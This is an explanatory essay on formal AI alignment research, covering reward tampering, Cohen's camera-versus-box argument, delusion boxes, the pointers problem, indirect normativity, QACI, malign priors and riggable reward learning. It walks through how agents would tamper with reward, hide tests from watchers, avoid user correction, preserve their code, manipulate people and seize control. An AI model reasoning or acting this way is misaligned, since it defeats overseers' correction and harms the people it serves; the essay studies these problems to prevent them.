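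Cohen accepts the objection for narrow tasks. He replies that an agent that has to learn on the job what success is must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, such as a score on a screen or a user typing "perfect, that's great". The agent can interfere with this observation, whatever anyone calls it. He also argues that evolution works slowly and only from what has actually happened, so it has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, while a training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy on situations that have never come up. This is a good answer to the comparison with evolution, but a weaker one to Turner, because it shows that training could produce an agent that pursues reward without showing how often it does.

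The agent must also plan rationally when it is uncertain, which includes acting to gain information when the information is worth more than what the agent gives up to get it. Cohen says he has designed an agent that breaks this assumption, but he had to do so on purpose, and he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it. A pessimistic agent he describes later in the interview shows how an exception might work. It keeps a set of models that fit the past well and judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. For a plan nobody has tried, some model in the set will predict a disaster, so the agent sticks to familiar plans.

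Next, the agent must not begin with a strong bias toward the box model. A chess program has such a bias because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a model of a planet with a computer on it that simulates a chess game. The program would never use a move to find out which was true. But once an agent has to understand cameras and computers for its work, the camera model adds very little complexity.

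One of the interviewers suggested holding paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that telling the agent also requires a signal, perhaps a button, and that "reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button" would then fit all the data. Each exclusion makes the camera model slightly more complicated and leaves the box model unchanged, so enough of them might lead the agent to favor the box model, and he would like people to try this. The exclusions would have to be of different kinds, since a hundred signalled by the same button add hardly more complexity than one.

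To test the two models, the agent puts a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera, and its reward matches the number on the paper. This result refutes the box model but not the camera model. This assumes that the agent can run some such test with little effort.

Whether the test is worth running depends on the odds and on how long the agent expects to continue. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 a step. Holding up a card marked 1 would earn 1 a step if the camera model is right, and would waste one step if the box model is right. If the agent gives the box model odds of *k* to 1 and has *N* steps left, the test is worthwhile when 0.3*N* is greater than 0.7*k*. At odds of 1,024 to 1 (a difference of ten bits), the agent needs at least 2,390 steps left, or about forty minutes at one reward a second. At a billion to one, it needs about 74 years. An agent that cares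 only about its next five rewards should run the test only if it gives the camera model a probability of about a third or more.

Short-sighted agents are therefore one way to avoid this problem, and Cohen recommends studying them. He warns, however, that an agent that cares about its reward until an hour has passed might gain by breaking the timer that measures the hour.

These figures don't account for the people watching the agent. If they would switch it off when they saw the card, the agent risks all its future reward by running the test, so a longer future no longer makes the test more attractive. At even odds between the models, the agent should leave the card alone if its chance of getting caught is above 18%. At 1,024 to 1, a chance of one in 2,400 is enough to deter it. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward. Presumably it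 can also find one that people wouldn't notice. It might not even need to look, because a fly landing on the lens would provide the same evidence without any action by the agent.

The last two assumptions concern what the agent can do once it believes the camera model. One is that some course of action would let it take and keep control of the camera. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, which Cohen and Hutter wrote for a general audience in The Conversation, explains why people would be the opponent. More energy can always reduce the risk to the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference, so the agent would want all of it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and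 Hutter, 2021) had already described this incentive to gain power over the supply of reward.

A designer could make a takeover impossible by limiting what the agent can do. Cohen describes an agent that can only display text to an operator sealed in a room with it, and whose goals concern only what happens before the door opens. It could still flatter or mislead the operator, and the rest of the world would get only what the operator could understand and carry out.

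His interviewers also said that taking over the world is very hard. Large groups of people have tried and failed, and other AIs might help stop an AI that tried. Cohen thinks a strong agent could win over the defenders by promising them all maximum reward forever. But that works only on defenders that want to control their own cameras, so it would not sway an AI that fails one of the earlier assumptions.

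Cohen considers the outcome likely in practice, but the argument depends on all of its assumptions holding, and it is about agents that maximise reward. The test with the sheet of paper shows such an agent what to maximise, because by definition it maximises the number that reaches its algorithm. If the paper blocks the view of a value learner that treats the typist's dial as evidence of what she wants, the learner can conclude that cameras are sometimes wrong and go on believing that she is what matters. The test gives it no reason to prefer either the record or the person, because no reading can show what the readings were meant to be evidence of, so the designers have to build that in.

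### The delusion box

Cohen's agent has to find a piece of paper, but eleven years earlier, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave their agent a device that can rewrite everything it observes. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and a delusion box that sits between that world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program *d* for the box. If the inner environment produces the observation *oᵉ*, the agent receives *o* = *d*(*oᵉ*). Initially, the box passes everything through unchanged.

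Ring and Orseau consider four agents, all modelled on AIXI, that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of what it observes | Sets the reward to 1 and leaves the rest alone |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, as judged from its observations | Fakes the observations that would show success |
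| Prediction-seeking | Correct guesses about its next observation | Feeds itself a sequence that it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it has ruled out | Avoids constant use of it |

Let *P* be the probability the reinforcement learner assigns to having a delusion box, and *r̄* the reward it expects without using one. Using the box yields an expected reward of at least *P*, while not using it yields at most *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*), even if every world without a box gives the maximum reward. So the agent will use the box by the time *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*), which is 77% when *r̄* is 0.7. The goal-seeking agent may use the box at a much lower probability, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking it takes three, a probability of 1 in 128 is enough.

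The prediction-seeking agent is interesting because it has no reward signal to steal. Its utility depends only on predicting its next observation correctly, yet it still prefers monotonous observations it has programmed itself to those from the world. Like the two agents above it in the table, it has a utility function that depends on observations and is easiest to satisfy by changing them. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends on its observations, but a sequence it has programmed itself teaches it nothing new about the world behind the box. Nobody would want it as an assistant, though, because its utility function gives the typist no more weight than anything else in the world.

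Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the best policy for the reinforcement learner is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. Its reward is fixed at 1, so it can lose reward only if its code changes, and it still sees the rest of the world well enough to watch for threats. This result is close to the fortress around the camera, though the argument for it is different. Ring and Orseau call their results statements and arguments, not theorems and proofs, and they assume the agent has already explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists.

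A natural repair is to define utility over states of the world and let observations serve only as evidence. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers the obvious way to do this, which is to score each history *h* of actions and observations by the utility *u* that the agent expects of the world *x*, given that history:

*u*′(*h*) = E[ *u*(*x*) | *h* ]

An agent that maximises *u*′ gains nothing from a delusion box. Its history includes its own actions, so it remembers programming the box and knows that the box's pleasant observations are not evidence that the world is good. Kosoy has other reservations, chiefly that somebody still has to supply *u*. The formula averages over many possible worlds, so a proof that the agent learns to do well in each particular world may not carry over to *u*′. A person and an AI also observe different things, and there is no natural joint probability distribution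 over both sets of observations, so it is hard even to state that their preferences agree.

### The typist as a camera

If *u* comes from the typist, it will be about things that she does not observe either. John Wentworth's 2020 post *The Pointers Problem* opens with an AI that shows a person snapshots of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. Unless the AI already treats it as important enough to point out, the person probably won't notice it and will rank that world about the same as one without a genocide, although they would much prefer the latter.

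Wentworth's diagnosis, given in his subtitle, is that human values are a function of humans' latent variables. A latent variable is something a model includes but nobody observes directly. Suppose the typist asks the AI to write to her aunt every week to make the aunt less lonely. The aunt's loneliness is a latent variable in the typist's picture of the world, but the typist can rate only the letters. Her ratings are equally consistent with wanting her aunt to be less lonely and with wanting letters that look to her as if they would help. An AI that relied on the ratings alone would learn to write letters that look helpful to her. *The pointers problem distilled* makes the general point that an AI relying only on feedback will optimise people's estimates of their values.

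The ambiguity between the box and the camera therefore recurs one step further from the AI, with the typist in the camera's place. The magic box hid this because it reports how good the world really is, which no person can do.

An advanced AI will probably know perfectly well what the typist means by "lonely". But if its training has made it pursue her ratings, it can use that knowledge to write letters that sound warm to her and bore the aunt. Understanding the word doesn't make the AI's goal refer to the aunt's loneliness. It does help with half of the problem. If the AI's model contains something that matches the typist's idea of loneliness, ordinary English may be enough to find it, which leaves the job of making the AI care about it.

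The match can also fail. If she wants the AI to comfort the ghost of her grandfather, and the AI's model contains no ghosts, then nothing in the model corresponds to what she means. Perhaps the AI should do whatever she would want if she stopped believing in ghosts, or perhaps it should do what she asked, such as lighting a candle for him. Somebody has to decide how her wishes apply to a world that differs from the one she believes in, because her ratings don't determine that.

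### A person defined by a finished record

An AI that is still learning from a live channel can interfere with it. Some proposals avoid the live channel by having the designers record a person, stop recording, and define the AI's goal in terms of the finished record. The AI might later overwrite the file on the disk, but the goal contains the recorded bits themselves, and the AI can't change what those bits were.

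This belongs to an approach that Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a specification mathematically exact. In outline, the construction goes like this:

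1. Researchers measure what goes into one person and what comes out, and store a long record of both.
2. They consider every program that turns inputs into outputs, and define H as the simplest one that reproduces the record. H stands in for the person.
3. They describe, again in mathematics, an imaginary setting in which H has a computer of enormous power and as much time as it wants. H can study ethics there, run simulations and consult copies of itself.
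4. H eventually outputs a utility function U.
5. The AI's goal is to maximise U.

Nobody runs H in this setting, because that would take more computing power than exists. The AI only has to reason about what U would probably be, as a mathematician can make good guesses about a number nobody has calculated. For example, it can be fairly sure that U will not recommend killing everyone, and can act on that long before it knows the details of U.

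The proposal depends mostly on its second step, which requires a simple program. Without that requirement, a plain table of the recorded inputs and outputs would also reproduce the record, but it would have no output for new inputs. A table is about as long as the record, so a program that works like a person is shorter only if the record holds more information than that program does. Typing provides far too little information if the program has to spell out a brain. At 200 characters a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, the typist produces 24 million characters a year, or about 24 million bits, since English carries roughly one bit per character. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and describing each with a single bit would take as much information as four million years of her typing. The program could be much shorter than that, because brains have a lot in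 common and it could generate one from a shorter description, but the estimate does suggest why anyone who took the proposal seriously would want to record much more than keystrokes.

The record also sets the boundary of what counts as the person. If that boundary is the log of what she typed, and her keyboard doubled the letter *e*, H will keep doubling it in the imaginary room. A more serious worry is that the room is nothing like the conditions of the recording. Two programs could agree on every recorded day of a typist's life and disagree completely about what she would do after a thousand years of reflection with a nearly unlimited computer. The definition picks the shorter program, but its length is a strange reason to trust its account of the good over the other's.

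Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any caveats. He didn't think he had an adequate solution to the control problem. Avoiding obviously terrible consequences is a low standard, but a goal such as "maximise what the camera sees" doesn't meet it.

### A question file and an answer file

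Tamsin Leake's proposal QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) requires two files and a stretch of time between them, but no model of the person.

1. Someone generates a large file of random data, called the question, and stores it on a computer. A person works at that computer for a fixed interval, perhaps a day, and at the end stores another file, called the answer.
2. The designers write the contents of the files into a formal definition. It considers programs that might describe the whole physical world, gives more weight to simpler ones, and searches each for the physical pattern that stores the question, such as a set of charges on a chip.
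3. At that spot, the definition swaps in a different file of the same size. The new file might ask what the AI should maximise. The rest of the world stays as it was.
4. The definition lets this altered world run on for the interval, then reads whatever now stands where the answer stood.
5. The new answer can ask for another round with another question, so that one imagined day can hand its notes to the next. At the end of the chain comes a formula that scores what the AI does.

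In QACI, as in Christiano's construction, the AI estimates the result of the procedure without carrying it out. Christiano's H has to be a good likeness of a person in conditions she has never experienced. But in QACI, the person has an ordinary day in her own room, except that a file that should contain noise contains a question instead. She can ring a friend for advice.

QACI also doesn't require anyone to define where the person ends and her surroundings begin. Everything that helps turn the question into the answer counts, including the chair, the coffee and the friend. QACI is therefore a fixed-port scheme whose ports lie in the past. It shares the log's weakness, because if a colleague sits down at the keyboard that day, the answer is his.

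The search for the question file can pick out the wrong copy. A gigabyte of random data holds eight billion bits, so the chance that a given stretch of the world matches it by accident is one in 2 to the power of eight billion. But the computer may hold the file on its disk, in its memory and in last night's backup, and the copy that is easiest to describe may not be the one the typist reads. If the definition swaps the backup while she opens the original, she sees random data, and her answer has nothing to do with the new question.

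### Who else could have produced the record

Christiano's H and Leake's search both rely on simplicity to find the right source of a record. In 2016, Christiano published an argument that casts doubt on this approach. It concerns the universal prior, AIXI's rule of giving shorter programs more weight. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument to rebut it, and name it after Descartes' demon.

A predictor of a complicated world has to give weight to many complicated programs. Some of these programs describe universes that contain intelligent beings. The beings might work out that a predictor is considering their universe as an explanation of its data, and that it reads a particular part of that universe as the output. They could then try to write the predictor's data into that part. They don't know what the data are, so they choose at random among worlds worth influencing, and some of them happen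 to choose the right one. Once the predictor relies on their output, they insert a well-timed error, such as an instruction that leads people to build an AI that serves the beings.

If the shortest program that reproduces the typist's record describes such beings, then H is their imitation of her. The imitation matches her on every recorded day, but in the imaginary room, where there is no record to check it against, it outputs a utility function the beings chose. QACI is vulnerable in a similar way, because its search could settle on a copy of the question file inside someone's simulation of her room.

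Christiano argues that a program describing a universe with a simulation in it could be shorter than one describing the world itself. To explain a record, a program must specify both the laws of physics and where in the world the record comes from, and specifying the location adds a lot of length. If the beings who run the simulation only include places where the data could influence something important, there are fewer locations to choose from, so specifying one takes less length. This may make up for the length added by describing the beings.

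Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe our physics, 300 to give an address anywhere in the world, and 100 to give an address among the important places. The plain account then takes 1,300 bits. The account by way of the beings takes 1,100 bits plus a description of them and their habit of broadcasting, so it is shorter if that description takes fewer than 200 bits.

Cohen and Hutter accept that the hypothesis is coherent but deny that a predictor would give it much weight. If it helps to concentrate on important places, they argue, a program can do that directly, without any beings. Suppose that defining "an important and exploitable place" takes 150 bits. The direct account then takes 1,250 bits. If the beings take 180 bits to describe, their account takes 1,280, which is shorter than the plain account but about a billion times less probable than the direct one. The beings must also choose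 a place at random, so their account has to include the bits for the address, just as the direct one does. Cohen and Hutter think Christiano is mistaken to start from the length of the address.

The disagreement comes down to whether it takes fewer bits to define an important place directly or to describe beings who would pick out such places for their own reasons. In Christiano's favour, a short program can produce a lot of complicated behaviour, and any being that wants influence has a motive to work out which places matter. Cohen and Hutter reply that intelligence alone wouldn't lead beings to do this. The beings would also have to be undeterred by the resources required, the likely futility of the attempt and the impossibility of ever checking whether it had worked. That seems right about most beings, but Christiano's argument requires only that some of them make the attempt.

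Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation involving the beings really were simpler, people should also believe that something like Descartes' demon has fed them everything they ever saw. Most readers will take this as a reason to reject the argument, though it won't persuade anyone who already thinks they probably live in a simulation.

They defend imitation learning, in which a system learns to predict what a person would do and then does it, but part of the defence doesn't carry over to a defined person. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a conspicuously bad imitation, which training discourages. Nothing discourages bad imitation in H once the record has ended, because nobody will ever see the real typist in the imaginary room and compare. H is also the single shortest program, so the beings' program needs to be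 only one bit shorter than the honest one to replace her completely. A predictor that averages over programs would still give the honest one a third of the weight.

The reply about complexity applies here unchanged, and if it is correct, the shortest program doesn't contain the beings at all. Nobody can check this by calculation, since no algorithm can find the shortest program for an arbitrary record. Christiano claims only that his argument may hold for the advanced systems people will end up building, not that it probably does. Kosoy designed her proposal to guard against this danger, with a test of causal closeness to the AI that a distant simulator is meant to fail.

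## When the AI can steer what it learns

An AI can't change a finished record, but if it is still asking the typist questions, it can affect her answers by choosing when to ask, how to phrase the question and whether to ask someone else instead. It may have an incentive to do this if it will later try to score well on whatever goal it has learned, because some answers will leave it with an easier goal than others.

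In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an AI can push its learning in a direction it prefers. "Online" means the AI acts on its reward function while still learning it, so people's feedback becomes one more thing it can optimise.

### Whom to ask about the garden

The typist's office has a bare yard, and an AI must find out whether to plant a garden there. It has time to ask only the typist or only her colleague. The typist would say yes with probability 0.9 and the colleague with probability 0.2, independently of each other. The AI treats the answer it hears as final.

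Armstrong and colleagues define a reward-learning process, ρ, as a map from histories of actions and observations to beliefs about the reward function. For each complete history *h*, it gives the probability P(*R* | *h*, ρ) that *R* is the right one. The garden example has four histories, because there are two people to ask and two possible answers. After a yes from either person, the process is certain of the reward function that favours a garden, and after a no, it is certain of the one that favours a bare yard.

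So the AI expects to conclude that the garden is the right goal with probability 0.9 if it asks the typist and 0.2 if it asks the colleague. Suppose it scores 10 points for planting a garden when that is right, 1 point for leaving the yard bare when that is right, and nothing for pursuing the wrong goal. Asking the typist has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 points and asking the colleague 2.8, so it asks the typist. If the points for the two goals were swapped, the expected scores would be 1.9 for the typist and 8.2 for the colleague, so it would ask the colleague. In both cases, the AI asks the person more likely to lead it to conclude that the higher-scoring goal is right.

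The definition doesn't require ρ to resemble learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's informal account of the work, gives the example of a coin that decides the AI's goal. The AI can look at the coin or turn it to the side it prefers. A process that adopts whichever goal the coin shows treats both actions the same way, although the AI learns something only by looking.

### Riggable and influenceable processes

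Two conditions separate looking at the coin from turning it over. The weaker one is that a process is unriggable if the AI cannot change the conclusion it expects to reach. In symbols, the sum

Σ_h P(*h* | *h_m*, π, ξ) · e_ρ(*h*)

must be the same for every policy π. Here *h_m* is the history so far, ξ is the AI's prior over possible environments, and e_ρ(*h*) is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that ρ gives them after *h*. The garden process is riggable because 0.9 and 0.2 are different.

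The stronger condition is that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment. A process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities of reward functions to environments μ in such a way that

P(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ_μ P(*R* | η, μ) · P(μ | *h*, ξ).

The AI's uncertainty about its goal then comes from not knowing which environment it is in, plus any uncertainty that η itself leaves. The AI can choose how much to find out, but it can't control what there is to find. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, for the same reason that a careful forecaster can't expect tomorrow's news to raise her estimate, because if she did, she would already have raised it.

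An unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose the typist and the colleague would each say yes with probability 0.55, independently. Whom the AI asks no longer affects the expected conclusion, but it determines the actual conclusion whenever they disagree, which happens 49.5% of the time. No rule η can describe this process. If she would say yes and he would say no, η would have to favour the garden, because a yes from her makes the garden certain. It would also have to oppose the garden in that same environment, because a no from him rules it out. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guessed that the weaker condition, unriggability, concerns the average effect of the evidence on the reward function, while the stronger one, uninfluenceability, concerns its effect in each individual case.

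Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is supposed to be a win for its own side. Before the toss, it can change the goal to a win for the other side. Because the coin is fair, this reversal leaves the odds between "white should win" and "black should win" at 50:50, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the goal anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

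The stronger condition does not rule this out. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same best policies, as some uninfluenceable process with a larger set of possible environments. The chess game can be redescribed this way by fixing in advance which colour ought to win and letting the agent's first action decide which colour it plays. All the probabilities stay the same, and the agent still takes the side that ought to lose, and loses. Whether it has corrupted its goal or only chosen which colour to play depends on which facts the designer regards as fixed.

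*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that an unriggable process that isn't uninfluenceable is also fragile. If the AI reads about plans for rose beds in the typist's diary, its estimate that she would say yes rises above 0.55 while its estimate for the colleague stays the same, and the process is riggable again. The estimates remain equal only if both answers have a common cause. The post's example is a ghost that possesses whichever person the AI asks. A more ordinary cause would be that the two colleagues had already agreed on an answer.

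### Paying to hear the right answer

A riggable process can lead an AI to act against every goal it might learn. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" if some other policy is sure to do better under every reward function the process could arrive at. An optimal policy under an unriggable process never does this. They prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the AI's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves mixtures of them, so the process learns in the same way as before but about different goals. A riggable process may therefore avoid this problem, but only because of the particular reward functions it uses.

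In the office example, suppose the AI is certain that the typist would say yes, but its learning process counts only an answer it has heard. She is abroad, and calling her lowers the AI's score by half a point. The AI calls her and then plants the garden. If it had planted the garden without calling, it would have scored half a point more, whether the right goal was a garden or a bare yard.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated robots that behave like this. A robot on a small grid doesn't know whether it should become a banker or a doctor. One step north is money, worth 10 to a banker, and one step south is a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The robot can ask its father, one step west, or its mother, two steps east, and each step subtracts 0.1 from its reward. The first answer settles its goal, and if it asks neither parent, it keeps giving the two careers equal weight. The researchers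 compared this standard robot with a second one, whose goal is the career the mother would have named if asked, and scored both by the mother's answer.

| What the robot believes the parents would say | Standard robot | Its score | Second robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back for the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
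| Any combination, all equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard robot loses some reward by walking to get an answer it already knows. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking because an answer would remove the half of the banker's reward that it still counts, and by its own calculation it earns 4.9. The third process is unriggable but influenceable, and the harm comes from cases where the parents disagree and the robot has asked the wrong one.

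### A coin that nobody tosses

The second robot illustrates a general fix. An AI told to maximise whatever someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot affect its goal, but if the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write the note itself. Armstrong and colleagues propose telling the AI to maximise whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI can still write a note, but that note is not evidence of what the envelope would have contained otherwise.

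For the garden, the designers could define the right answer as the one given by whichever person a fair coin would have chosen. In general they pick a default policy π₀, here "toss the coin and ask that person", and define

P(*R* | η, μ) = Σ_h P(*h* | π₀, μ) · P(*R* | *h*, ρ).

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Before the AI asks anyone, the probability that the garden is right is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55. If it then asks the typist and she says yes, the probability becomes ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6, because the coin was equally likely to pick her or the colleague, who says yes 20% of the time.

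| Person asked | Answer | How often | Probability that the garden is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typist | Yes | 90% | 0.60 |
| Typist | No | 10% | 0.10 |
| Colleague | Yes | 20% | 0.95 |
| Colleague | No | 80% | 0.45 |

Both pairs of rows average to 0.55, so the AI gains nothing by choosing its adviser for the answer it would like.

The repair has drawbacks. The two people disagree 74% of the time, and when they do, an AI that has heard both still gives each goal a probability of 0.5. Nobody will ever toss the coin, so the AI stays at 0.5 and has to act on an average of two incompatible goals. The designers also chose the equal shares. With a default policy of always asking the typist, the probability before anyone answers would be 0.9 instead of 0.55. The repair moves the choice of adviser from the AI to the designers, who still have to decide whose wishes count.

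The AI must also work out what people would have said in circumstances that never arose, and keep to that even if they now tell it something else. If the typist and the colleague both find a rare orchid in the yard and shout at the AI to stop digging, their shouts may not count, because under the default policy nobody would have been digging and they might never have noticed the flower. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an unriggable one must settle a great deal in advance. They add that if the process is "asking a parent", somebody has to define "asking" and "parent", and they leave those definitions to other work.

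### Drawing the routes to reward

Even a fixed goal can give an AI a reason to manipulate the person. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined a reward function that counts how often the AI's human teacher smiles. The AI cannot change this reward function, so the process passes the test, but the AI has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile. The commenter suggested that a better model would separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

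Causal influence diagrams show such separations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains the notation. A square stands for a decision of the agent, a diamond for something it tries to maximise, and a circle for any other variable. A solid arrow means that one variable may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. For the riggable garden process, a path of arrows runs from the choice of adviser to the answer, then to the AI's reward function, and then to its reward.

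An agent can have a reason to control a variable as a means to reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves this for diagrams with one decision, and calls such a reason an instrumental control incentive. It also proves that if there is such a path, at least one set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive, for instance when every variable on the path copies the one before it. The numbers in a particular case may be different, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one exists. *MONA* (2025) uses the criterion to prove that its training method, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, gives an agent no control incentive over later states and rewards.

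### Function, feedback and inputs

Everitt and colleagues apply the diagrams to what they call reward tampering, in which an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. They divide it into two main types. In the first, the agent influences the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number. This includes rewriting the code and tampering with the feedback that people use to train or update it. In the second, the agent corrupts the information that goes into the function.

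| Target | Example | Remedy | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The agent edits the program that scores it | Judge future plans by the present reward function | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and scores only states of the world |
| Feedback | The agent avoids a user who would correct it | Treat feedback as evidence of a fixed preference, or use the feedback people would have given under a safe policy | The designers know how feedback depends on preferences, or the agent can predict feedback in a world that didn't happen |
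| Inputs | The agent tapes a picture over its camera | Reward the agent's beliefs about the world, not the image | The reward function can interpret the beliefs, and observations sometimes reveal how the task is going |

The running example is a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the error, and stepping on certain tiles flips the sign of the reward for rocks or for diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

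An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has no reason to seek a more generous one. But if it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent plan as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user or seek out the tiles, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. The remedy also makes an assumption that is easy to overlook, which is that the reward function affects nothing besides the agent's own actions. If other agents can read the function, for example, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

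An agent that treats feedback as evidence, like the robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, goes to the user early to learn what it should collect. Under assumptions similar to those for the reward function, the only incentive it can have to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This can still be harmful, since a forceful interrogation may also be informative. The agent also needs a likelihood, the probability of each piece of feedback given the user's preference. Nobody observes the preference, so the agent can't learn the likelihood from its data and the designers must supply it. If they assume that feedback always comes from a roughly rational user, the agent will misread feedback that someone has corrupted.

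This remedy also requires that there is a preference to learn. Under *Uninfluenceable agents*, an early post on these definitions, one commenter doubted this for people's wishes about the distant future, which they may work out only through long reflection. Another replied that the wishes are already implicit in the algorithm the person's brain runs, because otherwise she would have no reason to care what the reflection concluded. They more or less agreed that something is there at the start, but differed over whether it is definite enough to act on.

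In Everitt and colleagues' example of input tampering, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its own lens. This raises a reward based on the image, but it need not raise one based on the agent's beliefs about the diamonds because, as with the delusion box, the agent remembers what it did. One design can combine the remedies to guard against both types of tampering, as long as all the assumptions hold.

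### An arrow that leads nowhere

Removing an incentive to influence someone does not remove the influence. Carey and his co-authors proposed a website that chooses posts by predicting what a user would click if her opinions stayed as they were. Changing her opinions then does not increase the website's reward. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, and the comments below it debate how much this achieves.

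One commenter gave an example in which the modification works. A site plans a chain of five suggested posts. A user clicks each cat post with probability 0.5 and leaves if she doesn't. She clicks a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks all the rest. Cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average and panda posts get 2, so an ordinary click-maximiser shows pandas. The modified site leaves the change in her taste out of its prediction, which gives pandas only about 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats. But the modified site will still change her opinions if every available post would do so.

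Armstrong and Gorman found a deeper difficulty in a video game that picks opponents so that players will buy expensive weapons. A new player who loses to someone with a flashy mace starts to overrate maces, but also learns how to fight with one. The designers try to repair the game by having it predict purchases as if the player's ranking of weapons hadn't changed. It then has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned to use a mace but didn't overrate it, and in its data the two always go together. The repair works if the game attributes past purchases to the ranking, but it could equally attribute them to the skill, and then it would keep pushing maces as before. If the data do contain a few players with the skill but not the ranking, they may be unusual, such as an artist who likes how the mace looks, and the game would predict that everyone buys like them.

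In a reply to the post, one of the criticised paper's authors agreed that a variable with no control incentive may still change as a side effect. They had added "instrumental" to the term "control incentive" for that reason. Armstrong answered that the danger went beyond side effects, because the AI could learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. His objection applies to the garden too. If the typist's answer and her mood always change together, an AI can't tell from its records what she would have said in a different mood.

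### Where the wire ends

Everitt and colleagues note that nobody can identify tampering from a list of states, actions and transitions alone. The special tiles in their grid are part of the reward function only because the researchers interpret them that way. They also assume well-defined channels for actions and observations. When the system includes a person, someone has to make the same kind of interpretation about her.

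Suppose that before asking the typist about the garden, the AI rearranges her predictive-text software so that "yes" appears at the top of the list and pressing the space bar accepts it. The AI starts with even odds that she wants the garden. She is in a hurry, and "yes" reaches the log. Without the change, the log would have matched her wishes 90% of the time. With it, the log shows "yes" 95% of the time if she wants the garden and 60% of the time if she doesn't.

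| Where the typist ends | What the AI did | Probability that she wants the garden |
|---|---|---|
| At the word she meant to type | Tampered with the wire between her and the log | 0.61 |
| At her muscles | Changed her surroundings, by altering the screen she was responding to | 0.61 |
| At the log, so that the software is part of her | Changed her mind, much as persuasion would | 0.90 |

An AI that draws the boundary at the log treats the altered answer as the typist's own and interprets it as it always has. It can calculate beforehand that rearranging the list will raise its expected conclusion from 0.5 to 0.72, so its learning process is riggable. If the AI uses either of the other boundaries and accurately estimates what the software does, its expected conclusion stays at 0.5 whatever it does to the list. The software and the typist's wishes are the same in all three cases.

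The boundaries at the intended word and at the muscles give the same probability, but the choice between them affects what designers allow the AI to do. If she ends at the intended word, a rule against interfering with the channel forbids the rearrangement. If she ends at her muscles, the same rule allows it, because the AI has only changed what is on her screen, as it does every time it answers a question. A rule against changing anything inside the person would forbid the rearrangement under the third boundary, but it would also stop the AI from telling her what a garden costs, since that might change her mind too.

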